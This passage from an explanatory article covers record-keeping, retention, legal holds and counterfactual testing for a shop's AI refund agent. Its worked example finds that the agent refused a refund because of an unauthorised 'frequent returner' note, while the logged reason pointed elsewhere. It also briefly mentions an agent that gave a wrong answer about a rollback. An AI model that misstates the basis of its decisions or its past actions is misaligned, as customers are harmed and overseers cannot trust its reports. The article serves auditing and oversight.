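| Redacted trace or summary | Suggest possible causes | Investigators and engineers | 30 days | Choosing what to test, fixing faults |
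| Provider's encrypted block | Continue the conversation | Nobody | Until the conversation ends | Returning it to the provider |
| Test result and final reason | Explain the decision | The customer and support staff | Two years | Replies to the customer, her bank or a court |

The agent's form no longer has a "reason" field. Of the five records, the company may ordinarily release only the test result and the reason based on it. It does not send customers a model's explanation of itself until a test has supported that explanation.

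The retention periods are examples. If a law requires a longer period, as the EU AI Act will for the logs of high-risk systems, that period applies. A deployer should also compare its own periods with its provider's, because deleting a trace after 30 days achieves less if the provider keeps the prompt for 55 days.

The shop also needs a way to suspend its deletion schedule. When a customer threatens to sue, the shop places a legal hold on the records of her case, which stops their deletion until the dispute ends. The hold should cover the provider's copy too, because the provider's own deletion period is already running. An article on AI and the disclosure of evidence in the National Law Review recommends tracing what it calls a chain of decision, from the source information through the prompt and the output to the human review and the final action. It advises against preserving every AI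 interaction, and says companies should know in advance where each part of the chain is. Courts are still deciding which parts they can demand. In May 2026 a US magistrate judge ordered a search for some of the prompts that an expert witness had used, but the order has been suspended while a party's objection is pending.

### One disputed refusal

The agent refuses the refund for the headphones. In its first message, the shop tells the customer only that it has not approved the refund and that she can ask for the reason and for a review by a member of staff.

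She asks on day 12, and the shop places a hold on her records. The record of facts shows that the agent looked up the delivery date, opened version 12 of the policy, retrieved the "frequent returner" note and refused. It also shows that no person approved the decision. The redacted trace mentions the 30-day window and "[health detail]" but not the note. An investigator with only the trace might have tested just the date and the hospital stay, but the record of facts shows that the note should be tested too.

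She reruns the decision on the same version of the model, using the saved tool results so that no test can pay out real money. She leaves out the old encrypted blocks, which some providers reject after an edit, so the model makes the whole decision again. Each of three facts can be present or changed, which gives eight versions of the case, and she runs each version 20 times. These are the first four versions.

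| Version of the case | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Parcel arrived 20 days ago | 20 |
| Hospital stay removed | 20 |
| "Frequent returner" note removed | 1 |

The other four combinations give the same pattern, with refusals whenever the note is present and hardly any when it is absent. The investigator can now tell a manager that the note led to the refusal, but the test doesn't show whether the shop should treat frequent returners this way. The manager checks the policy, finds nothing that allows it, and approves the refund as a late return with a good excuse.

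The shop writes to the customer, "Our system refused your refund because of a note on your account about earlier returns. Our policy doesn't permit that, and we have now paid you." If her bank asks about the case, the shop sends it the same explanation and the test result, and never gives "Outside 30-day return window" as the reason.

The shop can also look for other people the note affected. It can find them without reading the traces, by searching the records of facts for refusals in which the agent had retrieved a similar note. If it finds 300, it can test a sample or have staff reconsider all of them without the notes. Once the customer's case is closed, the shop lifts the hold, deletes the trace and the input when their retention periods expire, and keeps the record of facts and the test result.

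Sometimes the test will fail. The provider may have retired the model version, or the agent may refuse in 11 runs out of 20 whatever the investigator changes. If the customer complains on day 100, the input will be gone. In each case, the shop should admit that it can't establish the original reason, and a member of staff should make a new decision and explain it.

### What the design costs

The record of facts takes up little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 512 bytes per event. If a refund involves eight events, 10,000 refunds produce about 41 megabytes. An agent that logs 1,000 events per run produces half a megabyte each time, so a company with a million of these runs a day would add half a terabyte daily, not counting the content.

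Testing costs more. If each run costs two cents, the 160 runs for the headphones cost $3.20. Testing 200 disputed refusals would cost $640, while testing all 10,000 would cost $32,000, so the shop sends no reason with its first message. The customer therefore has to ask for a reason that she might have preferred to receive at once. For a decision that seriously affects someone, such as a refused loan, the lender should test first and include the reason with the refusal.

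The shop can reduce this drawback by letting ordinary code decide the simple cases. If code approves every on-time return of undamaged goods, the agent handles only the exceptions, and the shop can immediately give the other customers an accurate reason for the decision.

Early deletion also has a drawback, because some faults take a long time to appear. The shop could keep a random 1% of its redacted traces for a year, rather than only those that looked suspicious at the time. If a fault affects 100 decisions, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. It would probably miss a rarer fault, and a company that can't accept that risk needs a larger sample or complete traces.

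Staff time is the hardest cost to estimate. Someone has to manage the encryption keys, check the redaction, review the tests and release the holds. A small shop may not have the staff for all of this. If so, it would do better to keep the record of facts, delete the traces and let a person decide disputed refunds than to run the whole system badly. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings across six prominent open-source agent projects, so even the basic logs may need work before anyone can trust them.

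### When not to ask for an explanation

A company shouldn't ask a model to explain a decision that ordinary code made. The code already contains the rule, so the model could only paraphrase it or get it wrong. The company also shouldn't add a required field for the model's reasons to a form if nobody plans to read or test them. The model will fill in the field, and years later someone may mistake its answer for an official finding.

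After an incident, the company should secure the logs and backups before it questions the agent. The agent's answer may be wrong, as the one Lemkin received about the rollback was, and an agent that still has access to the system could do more damage while it answers.

Some questions are risky because the answers may contain sensitive information. If the shop asks why the agent considered a customer vulnerable, the reply may describe an illness she never mentioned, and the shop will then hold that description whether or not it is true. Staff should ask only if they need the answer to help her and have somewhere safe to keep it.

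A model still reasons when the deployer doesn't request summaries of its reasoning. Several of Anthropic's newest models don't let the deployer turn reasoning off, and the company charges for it even when it returns no text. But the deployer can leave the summaries off and turn them on for a task when someone has a use for them. For example, an investigator could use them to look for facts to test, then discard the text when she has finished.
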